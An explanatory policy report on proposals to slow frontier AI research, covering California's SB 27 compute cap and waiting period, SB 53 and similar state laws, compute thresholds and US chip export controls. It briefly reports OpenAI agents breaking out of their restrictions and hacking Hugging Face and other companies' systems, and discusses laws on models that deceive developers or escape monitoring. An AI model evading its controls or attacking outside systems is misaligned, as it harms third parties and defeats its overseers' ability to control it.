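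Deciding which computing jobs count as research is harder than counting the jobs. Companies train on some of the answers their models give to customers, so the same computation can serve a customer and improve the next model. Work on making a model more reliable may count as safety research and still produce a more capable product. A cap gives companies a reason to classify every doubtful job as something other than research.

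For the first 18 months, until 1 October 2028, the company's reports on these choices would not need independent verification, and the state would have no power to audit them. One forecaster at the AI Futures Project gives May 2027 as the median date for an AI system that can fully automate AI research, and the group's other analysts of the bill give dates later that year. By these forecasts, verification would begin after the automation that the bill is supposed to delay.

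The waiting period has the same weakness. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, points out that a company can evade almost any limit on research by doing the forbidden work on chips that nobody is monitoring. An inspector checking whether a new model helped with research therefore needs an account of all the company's computing power, even though the rule concerns only time.

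### Ways around the limits

Lifland and colleagues worry most about the exemption for smaller models, which they want the legislature to remove or revise. A developer that must wait several months to use its newest large model could train another with just under 10^25 FLOP and use it for research immediately. Training methods improve so quickly that this smaller model might well be better than the older large models the developer is allowed to use.

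The exemption may weaken the cap as well. Whether the bill covers a company depends on how much it spends on research involving models above 10^25 FLOP, so a company might avoid the cap by moving enough of that spending to smaller models. Researchers often test ideas on small models anyway.

Outsourcing is another problem. The bill allows a developer to sell access to a new model during the waiting period. A start-up could buy that access and immediately use the model for AI research, and the start-up's computing power would not count towards the developer's cap. If the developer then bought the start-up or licensed its results, it would obtain much of the research that the law had stopped it from doing itself. Legislators could make customers wait too, at least before using the model for AI research, but developers would then have to find out what their customers were working on.

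Lifland and colleagues like the definition of the waiting period but find it somewhat vague. Suppose engineers test a new model by asking it to speed up a small training run, which the bill permits as an evaluation. If the model finds a better setting and the company adopts it, the company has used the model's output to improve its training, and a court would have to decide whether a 1% gain was a "material" improvement. The company might also arrive at the same setting a week later by trial and error, so to prove a violation, the attorney general would need to show where the idea came from.

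Legislators can close some of these gaps before they vote, by lowering a threshold, specifying a unit of measurement or bringing forward a date. But tracing an idea from a model's answer to a change in the training code would remain difficult however they worded the bill.

### How long a new model should wait

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, also supports a waiting period. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), he called for slower progress because AI had begun to speed up its own development and OpenAI's agents had attacked other companies' systems. He thought a pause made little sense in 2023, because models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of advanced AI. He argued that models now show plenty of faults worth studying, and that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

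Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, sets out five elements for legislation:

- risk assessments by the companies
- testing and auditing by outsiders
- independent evaluators inside each company, with roughly the access of an employee
- a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement
- measures to pace the frontier as a whole

Under the speed limit, a company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve future ones, and an agency could extend the wait. Amodei sees self-improvement as a spectrum. At one end are routine jobs, such as writing code to filter data, for which AI companies have used models for years. At the other end, a model would build its successor with no human involvement or understanding. A waiting period avoids the need to find the exact point at which ordinary assistance becomes dangerous.

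Amodei's wait begins only when a model is "significantly" more capable, so somebody has to measure the improvement, and a company could make a series of small improvements without ever triggering the wait. Under SB 27, any change to the weights triggers it. That is easier to check, but it also covers trivial changes, such as an adjustment to a model's tone. Companies would probably keep an unchanged copy of each model for research while updating the version they sold.

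*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) estimates what different delays would achieve. Its estimates are medians from a model with wide uncertainty.

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| Wait of 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |
| Wait of 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

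The estimate for 60 to 90 days generously assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement. The delay grows over time, probably because developers have to wait before using each model to help build the next.

Anthropic has already adopted the 14-day wait as an experiment, for models that advance the frontier. As Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, the company also postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to secure the model's weights and improve its alignment. Amodei called this "very substantial", since American rivals are rarely more than a few months apart. In Lifland's model, the postponement would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks this estimate is slightly too low. Both judgements can be right, because a six-week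 delay can put a company behind its rivals while research continues and the industry as a whole hardly slows.

### Limiting computing power or capabilities

Some supporters of pacing would rather limit what models can do or how companies use them. Amodei wants governments to be able to block the training, internal use or release of any model that poses an unacceptable risk. Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, prefers blocking internal use to moving computing power away from research. Unlike a cap, which restricts harmless and dangerous research alike, their approach would let safe work continue at full speed.

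Lifland agrees that governments should have the power to block a model but expects constant disputes over the use of that power, because the science of assessing AI risk is so immature. A cap requires auditors who can count chip-hours, and it applies before anyone has agreed that a particular model is dangerous. elifland and romeo (2026), in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, rate caps as equal to or slightly better than waiting periods and would ideally combine them. The cap slows research immediately, and the waiting period keeps working in the longer term, when AI may do most of the research.

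A federal discussion draft, the SAFE AI Act, would let the government limit how fast AI capabilities grow. *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), by the publication Transformer, reports that the draft would also place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. The draft has one Republican backer, and most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months.

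A limit on capability growth would cover small, efficient models as well as large ones, so it would avoid SB 27's largest gap. But it would require a unit for measuring capability, and officials might be able to apply it only after training, when the model would already exist and thieves could steal it.

In December 2026, Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said that improvements in algorithms had driven most of the recent growth in capabilities, and that outsiders had usually overestimated how much computing power went into training Claude models. Both points count against using the size of a training run to decide which models a law covers. But Kaplan also called computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, because researchers need it to find better algorithms. His remarks support a cap on a company's total research computing, as in SB 27, but suggest that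 the bill uses the wrong measure for its exemption.

### China and Washington

The most familiar objection to pacing is that China would catch up. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) argues in reply that the United States has about nine times as much AI computing power as China, and that this advantage will matter more as AI does more of the research. Parrack also considers what would happen if China pooled its computing power and American companies did not.

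A rough calculation shows how much the level of the cap matters. Suppose China has 1 unit of computing power and spends 64% of it on research, the share in Larsen and Dean's sample. If the United States has 9 units and a 40% cap, it can spend 3.6 on research. Five companies splitting that evenly would have 0.72 each, slightly more than the 0.64 available to a pooled Chinese project. With a 15% cap, each would have 0.27, less than half as much as the Chinese project. Together, the American companies would still have about twice as much as the Chinese project, but they do not share their results.

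Lifland and colleagues argued in August that a domestic slowdown would also slow China, because the American models that Chinese companies could copy or steal would be less advanced. This helps only while Chinese companies are behind. Lifland thinks a safe outcome requires many years of slower progress, and therefore an agreement with China. Amodei seems more hopeful about what the United States can do by itself, and rejects a pause partly because an authoritarian state might build advanced AI first.

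Mowshowitz expects other critics to say that the bill protects the largest laboratories from competition, and answers that those laboratories are the ones it restricts. This is true of the two limits, which don't affect smaller developers until they reach $1 billion. Mowshowitz's own reservation was that officials might apply such a law badly or too aggressively. A year earlier, that fear would have been reason enough to oppose it. The officials have not become more experienced since then, but Mowshowitz now considers delay the greater risk.

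Congress could also stop the bill. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) describes a bipartisan draft, the Great American AI Act, that would override state laws on the development of AI models for three years. Amodei opposes overriding state laws so broadly. He argues that federal law should set a minimum and leave states free to go further in most areas (quoted in Mowshowitz, *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, 2026). If the draft became law as written, California might be unable to enforce either the cap or the waiting period during those three years.

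## State laws on the largest AI developers

California already regulates the companies that SB 27 would slow down. Senate Bill 53 was the first American statute written specifically for frontier AI. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. New York and Illinois have since passed similar laws. All three laws require the largest developers to disclose how they manage catastrophic risks, but they forbid very little research.

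### What SB 53 requires

*California SB 53* (2025), as reproduced in AGORA, a database of AI laws, defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations. Anyone who has trained one, or begun to, is a frontier developer. A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Most of the law's duties apply only to large developers.

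The law concerns catastrophic risk, which it defines narrowly. A single incident would have to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The model would also have to give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carry out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evade its developer's or user's control.

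A large developer must:

- publish a safety framework and follow it, explaining how it assesses catastrophic risks, protects model weights and manages the dangers of using its models internally
- publish a report with each new frontier model it releases, including summaries of its risk assessments
- send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the risks of internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses
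- report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury
- give safety staff an anonymous way to raise concerns

Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents and publish basic facts about the models they release. But the clause on fines mentions only large developers, so a smaller one that hid an incident would break the law without facing a fine under it.

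Only the attorney general can sue, and the maximum fine is $1 million per violation. That is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company that counts as large, and about ten minutes of revenue for a company that takes in $50 billion a year.

The public sees only part of what companies disclose. A developer can remove trade secrets and security details from the documents it publishes if it describes and justifies the redactions and keeps the originals for five years. The incident reports and the summaries on internal use are exempt from California's public records law.

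### What developers may still do

A large developer could legally train a model with 10^27 operations and then let it design its own successor with almost no human supervision. SB 53 does not require the company to notify anyone before training. It also requires no release report while the model stays inside the company, because it defines deployment as giving a model to a third party. The framework has to explain how the company manages the risks of internal use, and the company's next summary to the state has to cover any assessment of those risks. Moses (2026) points out in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* that no California law sets a safety standard that a frontier model must meet, even before release.

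These laws come closest to restricting research by requiring each company to follow its own framework. If a company has promised to stop training when a model reaches a certain capability, it breaks the law by continuing. This avoids the problem of having officials define dangerous research, because each company writes its own definition. But a company can also revise its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Precise promises also expose a company to more legal risk than vague ones.

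*Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), by ARI, an advocacy group that wants stronger rules, objects that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance. Enforcement depends on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The law's special whistleblower protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical incidents. An engineer who discovers a problem while fixing a data centre, for example, has to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

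An earlier draft of the law would have required independent audits starting in 2030. Legislators removed that requirement to address opponents' concerns, according to a California Assembly committee analysis. ARI quotes Newsom as saying that the law "does a little, not enough".

### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027. *California's SB 53*, an analysis by the Future of Privacy Forum, describes the version that the legislature passed in 2025. That version would have prohibited developers from releasing models that posed an "unreasonable risk of critical harm", with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

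New York then moved closer to California by adopting its definition of a frontier model in amendments in March 2026, as Center for Data Innovation's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* recounts. The maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). New York still has a shorter deadline than California for reporting incidents, as well as an oversight office, and it has opened a register of large developers. CSIS, a Washington think tank, regrets in its comparison *Toward a Federal Framework* that the act lost its protections for whistleblowers.

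Illinois's Senate Bill 315, which the governor signed in July 2026, goes further than the California and New York laws by requiring an independent audit of large frontier developers every year from 2028. Legislators in both of those states had considered outside evaluations and abandoned them. The GW Regulatory Studies Center thinks the three laws look deliberately coordinated, with California requiring transparency, New York creating an oversight office and Illinois requiring audits.

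| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with audits from 2028 |
| Who has the main duties | Developers of a model above 10^26 operations with more than $500 million in revenue | The same | The same |
| Safety framework | Must publish | Must publish | Must publish |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are at immediate risk | 72 hours; 24 hours if lives are at immediate risk | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are at immediate risk |
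| Outside audit | Optional | Optional | Every year |

The audits address ARI's complaint, since an auditor can compare what a company does with what it has promised. They do much less to strengthen the promises themselves. If a company's framework allows a dangerous experiment, the company can run the experiment and still pass the audit.

### Why Newsom vetoed SB 1047

California had earlier come close to regulating research directly. Senate Bill 1047, written by State Senator Scott Wiener, who also wrote SB 53, passed both chambers in 2024. It would have required developers to have safety protocols, protection against hackers and the ability to shut the model down completely before they started training a model above the bill's threshold. These duties would have applied even if the company never released the model.

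FPF lists other provisions that SB 53 left out. Developers would have had to hire auditors every year and report incidents within 72 hours. Fines could have reached 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model for a first violation, and 30% for later ones. For a model that cost $100 million to train, that would be $10 million and $30 million. CSIS adds that companies renting out computing clusters would have had to check who their customers were.

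The shutdown requirement, known as a kill switch, was among the most controversial parts of the bill. Critics said it was technically infeasible and would discourage developers from publishing models openly. They had a point about published models, because a developer cannot switch off copies that other people have downloaded. AI companies campaigned against the bill, and eight of California's representatives in Congress took the unusual step of intervening (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*).

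Newsom gave a different reason in his veto message. He wrote that the bill could give the public "a false sense of security" by concentrating on the largest and most expensive models, since smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous or more so. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system was used in risky settings. He asked for rules based on evidence about how AI was developing, and convened a group of experts. The group's *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) recommended an approach called "trust but verify", which became the basis of SB 53.

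The objection about small models applies at least as strongly to SB 53. Both bills set their main threshold at 10^26 operations, but SB 1047 also had a threshold for fine-tuned versions of covered models, at 3 × 10^25 operations and $10 million, which SB 53 lacks. Newsom could reply that a gap matters less in a law that only collects information, because nobody relies on it to prevent a disaster. That is a reasonable defence of signing SB 53, but it does not explain why he rejected SB 1047 for leaving out small models instead of asking for a wider bill.

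The veto changed what legislators elsewhere proposed. According to Carnegie Endowment (2025), later state bills focused more on transparency and less on liability, partly in response to the controversy. CSIS finds that the strictest American bills have failed, while modest ones with requirements similar to what companies already do have become law.

### Counting to 10^26

A developer can estimate the operations in a training run from the size of the model. As a rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, a word or piece of a word in the training data. A model with 500 billion parameters trained on 20 trillion tokens would therefore need:

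6 × (5 × 10^11) × (2 × 10^13) = 6 × 10^25 operations

An auditor could check the answer against the hardware. If 25,000 H100 chips run at 40% of their theoretical speed, they perform about 10^19 operations a second and reach 10^26 in 117 days.

SB 53 counts the operations used in the first training run and in any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material change the developer makes to the model. If the model above received another 3 × 10^25 operations of reinforcement learning, its total would be 9 × 10^25, just below the threshold. An upgrade a few months later that took 2 × 10^25 would raise the total to 1.1 × 10^26. The upgraded version would legally be a frontier model, even if it were only slightly better than the previous one.

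The rule is less clear about distillation, in which a small model learns from a large one's answers. Suppose a company trains a large model with 2 × 10^26 operations, then uses it to train a small model with only 3 × 10^25. The statute does not explicitly count the large model's training towards the small one's total, and the most natural reading is that it doesn't count. The company could then release the small model without the report that SB 53 requires for frontier models. New York's original bill explicitly covered distilled models, but amendments removed that language. CSIS thinks legislators may have realised that naming one technique would leave out others with the same effect.

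Training totals also leave out the computation a model uses to answer questions. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that wants to replace fixed thresholds, notes that newer reasoning models rely heavily on computation at that stage. Two models with the same training total can therefore have very different abilities.

### How the threshold ages

The 10^26 figure comes from an executive order that President Biden issued in October 2023, when no model on the market had reached it. Grok 3, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in February 2025, was the first to do so. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimated that algorithmic progress cuts the computation needed for a given capability about sixfold each year.

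At that rate, a capability that takes 10^26 operations today will take 10^26 ÷ 6^t after t years. The requirement falls to 10^25 when 6^t = 10, so t = log 10 ÷ log 6 ≈ 1.29 years, or about 15 months. MIRI's draft treaty relied on a slower estimate, a threefold improvement each year, at which the same drop would take 25 months.

| Years after the threshold is set | Operations for the same capability, at sixfold progress | At threefold progress |
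|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10^25 | 3.3 × 10^25 |
| 2 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 1.1 × 10^25 |
| 3 | 4.6 × 10^23 | 3.7 × 10^24 |

Biden issued his order slightly more than three years ago. If either estimate is roughly right, a developer can now build a model as capable as those the order was meant to cover while staying far below the threshold. These rates are averages, and progress on a particular dangerous skill may be faster or slower.

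The threshold also becomes too broad over time. Chips are getting cheaper and companies are buying more of them, so more models exceed it each year. The Center for Data Innovation cites a projection by the research group Epoch AI of roughly 30 notable models above 10^26 operations by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Many of them will be well behind the frontier by then. Lowering the threshold every year would cover more of the efficient models, but also even more of the harmless ones.

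### Whether SB 53 covers Claude

Kaplan disclosed that most of Anthropic's 2026 models stayed below 10^26 operations, the threshold in SB 53. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that some of these models set new records. SB 53 counts more than the first stage of training, but the models still appear to fall below its threshold, because backslashN reports a clarification that Kaplan's figure includes reinforcement learning and other later training.

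Most of the year's Claude models therefore seem to fall outside the law's definition of a frontier model. This is not certain, because when a new model updates an older one, the law adds the older model's training to the total, and Anthropic may have counted differently.

Anthropic is probably covered. Kaplan said "most", and a commenter on backslashN's post noted that the statement is consistent with Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, having exceeded the threshold. One such model would make Anthropic a frontier developer, and its revenue would make it a large one.

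However, most of a large developer's duties concern only its frontier models. It has to apply its framework to those models, publish reports on them and tell the state about incidents that involve them. The law encourages it to report incidents involving its other models but doesn't require it to. If one of the smaller Claude models escaped control and somebody died, Anthropic would not have to tell the Office of Emergency Services. The whistleblower section covers all of a frontier developer's general-purpose models, whatever their size, so it could protect a member of Anthropic's safety staff who reported the incident.

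Public estimates suggest that few models are covered. In May 2026, CSIS found only three models above 10^26 operations in Epoch AI's data, all from 2025: Grok 3, Grok 4 and OpenAI's GPT-4.5. About fifteen more were between 10^25 and 10^26. The true number may be higher because Epoch AI cannot see what companies keep secret, but a state official relying on public information would have the same problem.

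### The first year of SB 53

The most serious test so far came when OpenAI's agents broke out of their restrictions and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Pho reports that the state did not consider this serious enough to require a report under SB 53. The law's definition of a critical safety incident helps explain why. It covers theft of a model's weights or loss of control only if somebody dies or is injured, and other harm only if it amounts to a catastrophe.

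The definition also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The agents at OpenAI got around controls, but it is a matter of judgement whether they deceived the company and whether this showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Wiener told Pho that Newsom should have signed SB 1047.

Two think tanks have assessed SB 53, and both support its basic approach. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a study for the Carnegie Endowment, says that policymakers may entrench bad rules if they act early and leave people exposed if they wait, and that SB 53 is meant to reduce this dilemma by producing evidence that later laws can use. The study calls the law "a critical first step" and notes that it has already inspired the laws in New York and Illinois. But it recommends that California build up independent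 evaluation, make sure it learns of serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. Some of the study's contributors have since moved to Anthropic or to the state office that receives the reports.

*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a generally pro-market think tank, calls compulsory transparency the right starting point because the technology changes too fast for detailed rules to keep up. Koonin's position is similar. Disclosure is the one kind of rule that many sceptics and supporters of regulation both accept.

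It is harder to show that SB 53 has changed how companies do research. The legislature noted in the act that major developers were already publishing safety frameworks voluntarily. The law made those promises legally binding and made it an offence to mislead the public about them. It has not yet produced public statistics on incidents. The Office of Emergency Services must publish anonymised figures every year, starting in 2027.

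In September 2026, California Governor Newsom signed laws to certify independent reviewers of AI models and regulate AI auditors. The governor's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) presents these laws as a continuation of the state's earlier work. Moses points out that developers do not have to use these reviewers or auditors. If someone later sues over harm from a model, a court may consider such a review but need not treat it as decisive.

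The same order asked officials for recommendations on mandatory reviews, auditors stationed inside companies, wider incident reporting and kill switches. When the recommendations appeared in November, Newsom promoted the kill switch (CalMatters, *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*, 2026), though two years earlier he had vetoed a bill that contained one.

In December, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced Assembly Bill 1 to strengthen SB 53. Mowshowitz strongly supports it and says it would bring the law "closer to what it should have been in the first place". Another bill, SB 11, would impose an outright moratorium. California's legislators are now proposing much stronger restrictions than those they removed from SB 53, though neither bill is law.

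### Where to draw the line

To keep its threshold up to date, SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend each year, starting by 1 January 2027, whether to change the definitions of frontier models and developers. Only the legislature can change them. An earlier draft would have let the attorney general do so by regulation, which would have been faster but would have let one official decide which companies the law covered.

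Anthropic proposed a lower threshold for the whole country. In October 2026, Politico published a confidential bill that the company had been circulating in Congress, with a threshold of 10^25 operations. Critics disputed the figure. By CSIS's count, it would have covered about eighteen models in May instead of three, and it would probably cover many of the Claude models that SB 53 misses. But it would also cover models well behind the frontier. If progress is sixfold a year, lowering the limit from 10^26 to 10^25 offsets only 15 months of progress, so doing it once would not solve the problem for long.

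Safety advocates had other complaints, which The Next Web describes in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). The bill would not have required evaluators to have a licence, and it would have let the government block a model only by persuading a court that a catastrophe was imminent. It would also have overridden some state laws. Anthropic said this part was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

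Some thresholds use revenue instead of counting operations. Revenue is easy to check because companies already report it to tax authorities, and a revenue threshold spares small firms the paperwork. But revenue measures sales, and a laboratory funded by investors could spend billions on training without having any. SB 53 would not even require such a laboratory to write a safety framework.

A spending test would cover that laboratory. A bill in Michigan would apply to models that cost more than $5 million in computing power, if the developer had spent at least $100 million on models over the previous year. CSIS thinks the drafters had in mind DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that reportedly cost only $6 million. Unlike a count of one model's training, the annual total would include the many experiments behind a cheap final run. It would also be harder to evade by splitting a project into several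 small models. But a company could still dispute which salaries and chips belonged to the project, and a foreign company might not disclose its accounts.

The Center for Data Innovation proposes defining frontier models by what they can do. Congress would ask the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body that tests AI models, to write the definition with industry's help and update it regularly. Figures that Kaplan published support the idea. GPT-4.5, one of the three models above California's threshold, scored 137 on an index of capabilities, while OpenAI's o3, which was not among the three, scored 149. The comparison is rough because Anthropic compiles the index itself and the test conditions varied, but the model that California regulates seems to be the less capable one.

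Capability tests come too late to decide who must take precautions during training. They would also conflict with SB 53, which requires the Department of Technology to prefer definitions that are simple, that outsiders can verify, and that developers can apply before training a model. Thresholds based on computing operations or money meet these conditions much better.

A law could combine the two kinds of test, using a spending threshold to determine which companies must let evaluators in and the evaluators' results to determine what happens to a particular model. Anthropic now favours something like the second part of this. According to Radar Digital, it wants independent evaluators with access to the laboratory, combined with tests of what models can do, whether they can escape monitoring, and how much of the work on new models they perform.

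### The White House accord and the FRONTIER Act

The federal government has relied on voluntary commitments. AI companies signed a set of them, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, on 29 September 2026. Reuters reports in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later.

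The accord would put auditors in place about a year before Illinois requires audits. It covers named companies, so nobody has to count computing operations to determine which developers qualify. But a company can withdraw or hire an undemanding auditor without breaking any law.

Transformer reports that the FRONTIER Act, a bill from Representative Lori Trahan of Massachusetts, would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of frontier models and let officials block dangerous ones, while leaving stronger state laws in place. But the revised version contains no binding federal safety standards, so a developer could not know in advance what would get a model blocked, and officials might have to argue over what "dangerous" means in each case.

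| | State laws | White House accord | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | Catastrophic risks that officials do not know about | Poor safety controls inside leading companies | Dangerous frontier models |
| Trigger | 10^26 operations and, for most duties, $500 million in revenue | A company's signature | For blocking a model, a finding of danger |
| Detection | Company reports and whistleblowers; in Illinois, audits from 2028 | Auditors that the companies hire | Federal evaluations |
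| Enforcer | State officials, such as California's attorney general | Nobody | A new regulator in the Commerce Department |
| Effect | Legally binding safety frameworks; further state bills | Auditors due by the end of 2026 | None: not law |

The state laws could give federal standards more force than they have under federal law. Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026) explains that all three laws let developers meet some of their duties by following equivalent federal standards. California allows this for incident reporting, and the federal standard can be nonbinding guidance as long as it is at least as strict as the state's. A developer that chose to follow the guidance and then ignored it would be violating state law, so California could take it to court over a standard that is voluntary at the federal level.

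## Export controls on AI chips

The United States already has rules meant to slow AI development, but only in certain other countries, chiefly China. Since October 2022, companies have needed a licence to send the most powerful AI chips there, and for most of that time the government's policy has been to refuse licences. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security issues and enforces these export controls. They are the longest test so far of whether a government can slow AI development by restricting computing power.

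In the first rule, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), the Bureau of Industry and Security gave mainly military reasons. It said China was using advanced computing to design nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles, speed up military decisions and monitor its citizens. The rule also restricted exports of machines for making advanced chips, and required Americans to get a licence before helping Chinese factories make such chips. Without these restrictions, China could more easily have made its own replacements for the chips it could no longer buy.

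### Measuring a chip

Many older export controls apply only if the seller knows that the buyer will use a product for something forbidden, such as a missile programme. The bureau wrote that China's policy of combining civilian and military research made it hard to tell how a buyer would use a product. The 2022 rule avoids this problem for AI chips by listing the product itself. A Chinese hospital needs the same licence as a Chinese weapons laboratory, so nobody has to prove what the buyer intends.

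The rule identifies a chip by its performance. Since 2023 the bureau has called its measure total processing performance, or TPP:

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bit length of each operation

The bit length is the number of binary digits in the numbers the chip works with. Chips calculate faster with shorter numbers, and the multiplication corrects for this. In the bureau's own example, a chip reaches the limit of 4,800 with 300 trillion operations a second at 16 bits or 600 trillion at 8 bits. Two of Nvidia's chips fall on opposite sides of that limit:

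- H100: 989 × 16 = 15,824, more than three times the limit
- H20: 148 × 16 = 2,368, about half the limit

The rule uses the highest speed listed in the manufacturer's manual or brochure for the chip, excluding gains from sparsity, a shortcut for calculations in which many of the numbers are zero. Nvidia's brochure for the H100 also lists a speed that includes this shortcut, and using it would double the result. Because the bureau chose the method of measuring, two exporters with the same chip should get the same answer. SB 27, the California bill that would cap computing power for research, would let each developer choose its own method.

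### Chips designed around the limits

In 2022 a chip needed an export licence only if it met two conditions. Its performance score, which is the number of operations it can do per second (in trillions) multiplied by the bit length of each operation, had to be at least 4,800, and it had to exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Nvidia's A100, then the standard chip for AI, met both conditions, with a score of 312 × 16 = 4,992 and a link speed of exactly 600 gigabytes a second.

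About a month after the rule took effect, Nvidia announced the A800 for Chinese customers. It calculated as fast as the A100, but its links to other chips were slower, at 400 gigabytes a second. The H800 followed in 2023. It matched the H100's speed in 16-bit calculations but had the same 400-gigabyte links.

| Nvidia chip | TPP | Link speed (gigabytes a second) | Licence needed for China, 2022 rule | Licence needed for China, 2023 rule |
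|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | Yes | Yes |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | No | Yes |
| H100 | 15,824 | 900 | Yes | Yes |
| H800 | 15,824 | 400 | No | Yes |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | No | No |

Slow links between chips hinder training because the chips must constantly share their results, but good engineers can work around much of the problem. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800 chips in about two months.

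A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) closed this gap by dropping link speed as a condition. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that Nvidia had designed its Chinese chips around that limit. When exporters complained that the 2022 rule had taken effect too quickly, the bureau replied that six months' notice would have let Chinese buyers stockpile equipment and parts. Because of the gap, those buyers had twice that long to stockpile A800s and then H800s.

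The revision also added a limit on performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the silicon in square millimetres. The Bureau of Industry and Security meant it to "preempt future workarounds". According to the law firm Baker McKenzie, one such workaround was to replace a restricted chip with a larger number of smaller ones.

If Nvidia cut the H100, which has an area of 814 square millimetres, into four equal chips, each would have a TPP of 3,956, below the 4,800 threshold. The revised rule would still cover them, because it applies to data-centre chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 5.92, and their density would stay at 15,824 ÷ 814 ≈ 19.4. Ten equal chips would fall outside the rule, with a TPP of 1,582 each, but connecting so many small chips would waste much of their speed.

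A lower tier covers weaker chips that are still useful for training. According to Export Compliance Daily, a trade publication, a chip falls into this tier if it has a TPP of at least 2,400 and a density of at least 1.6, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2. Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, has a TPP of 2,368 and a density of about 2.9. Its TPP is far below the well-known limit of 4,800, but it would have needed a licence if it had been 1.4% faster, because at its density the threshold is 2,400.

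TPP also leaves out memory speed, which often matters more than calculating speed when a model is answering questions. The H20 has faster memory than the H100, so it can match or beat the H100 at this work despite having less than a sixth of its TPP. TPP became a worse proxy for a chip's value to developers as they came to rely more on reasoning models and reinforcement learning, both of which require a model to generate a lot of text.

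The revised rule covers more than it needs to in other places. CSET notes that it includes fast gaming chips as well as those used to train frontier models. The bureau received 43 comments on the 2022 rule, covering 78 topics. One commenter warned that only a small group of specialists could fully understand the rule, and that cautious firms would stop legal exports too. The bureau disagreed but simplified the calculation.

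### From worldwide limits to sales of the H200

In its last weeks the Biden administration extended the controls to more products and countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) restricted the fast memory that AI chips need and more kinds of chip-making equipment. The bureau's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), known as the "diffusion rule", followed in January. It would have exempted 18 close allies and limited most other countries' imports of computing power, with a standard allowance per country of a total of 790 million TPP through 2027, or about 50,000 H100s.

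The diffusion rule also controlled the weights of unpublished models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the threshold that California later adopted in SB 53. Weights are much harder to control than chips, because an employee can send them abroad without passing through customs. A company could also have avoided the licence requirement by publishing its model's weights.

Nobody found out how well this would work, because the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. According to the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, exporters had until 15 May to comply with most of it. The bureau formally removed most of the rule, including the entry for model weights, in November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

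US policy on chip sales to China changed several times. In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it would need a licence for the H20 after all. By August the government was granting those licences, and Nvidia had agreed to pay it 15% of the revenue from the sales. In December President Trump said he would allow sales of the H200, which has the same calculating speed as the H100 but more and faster memory.

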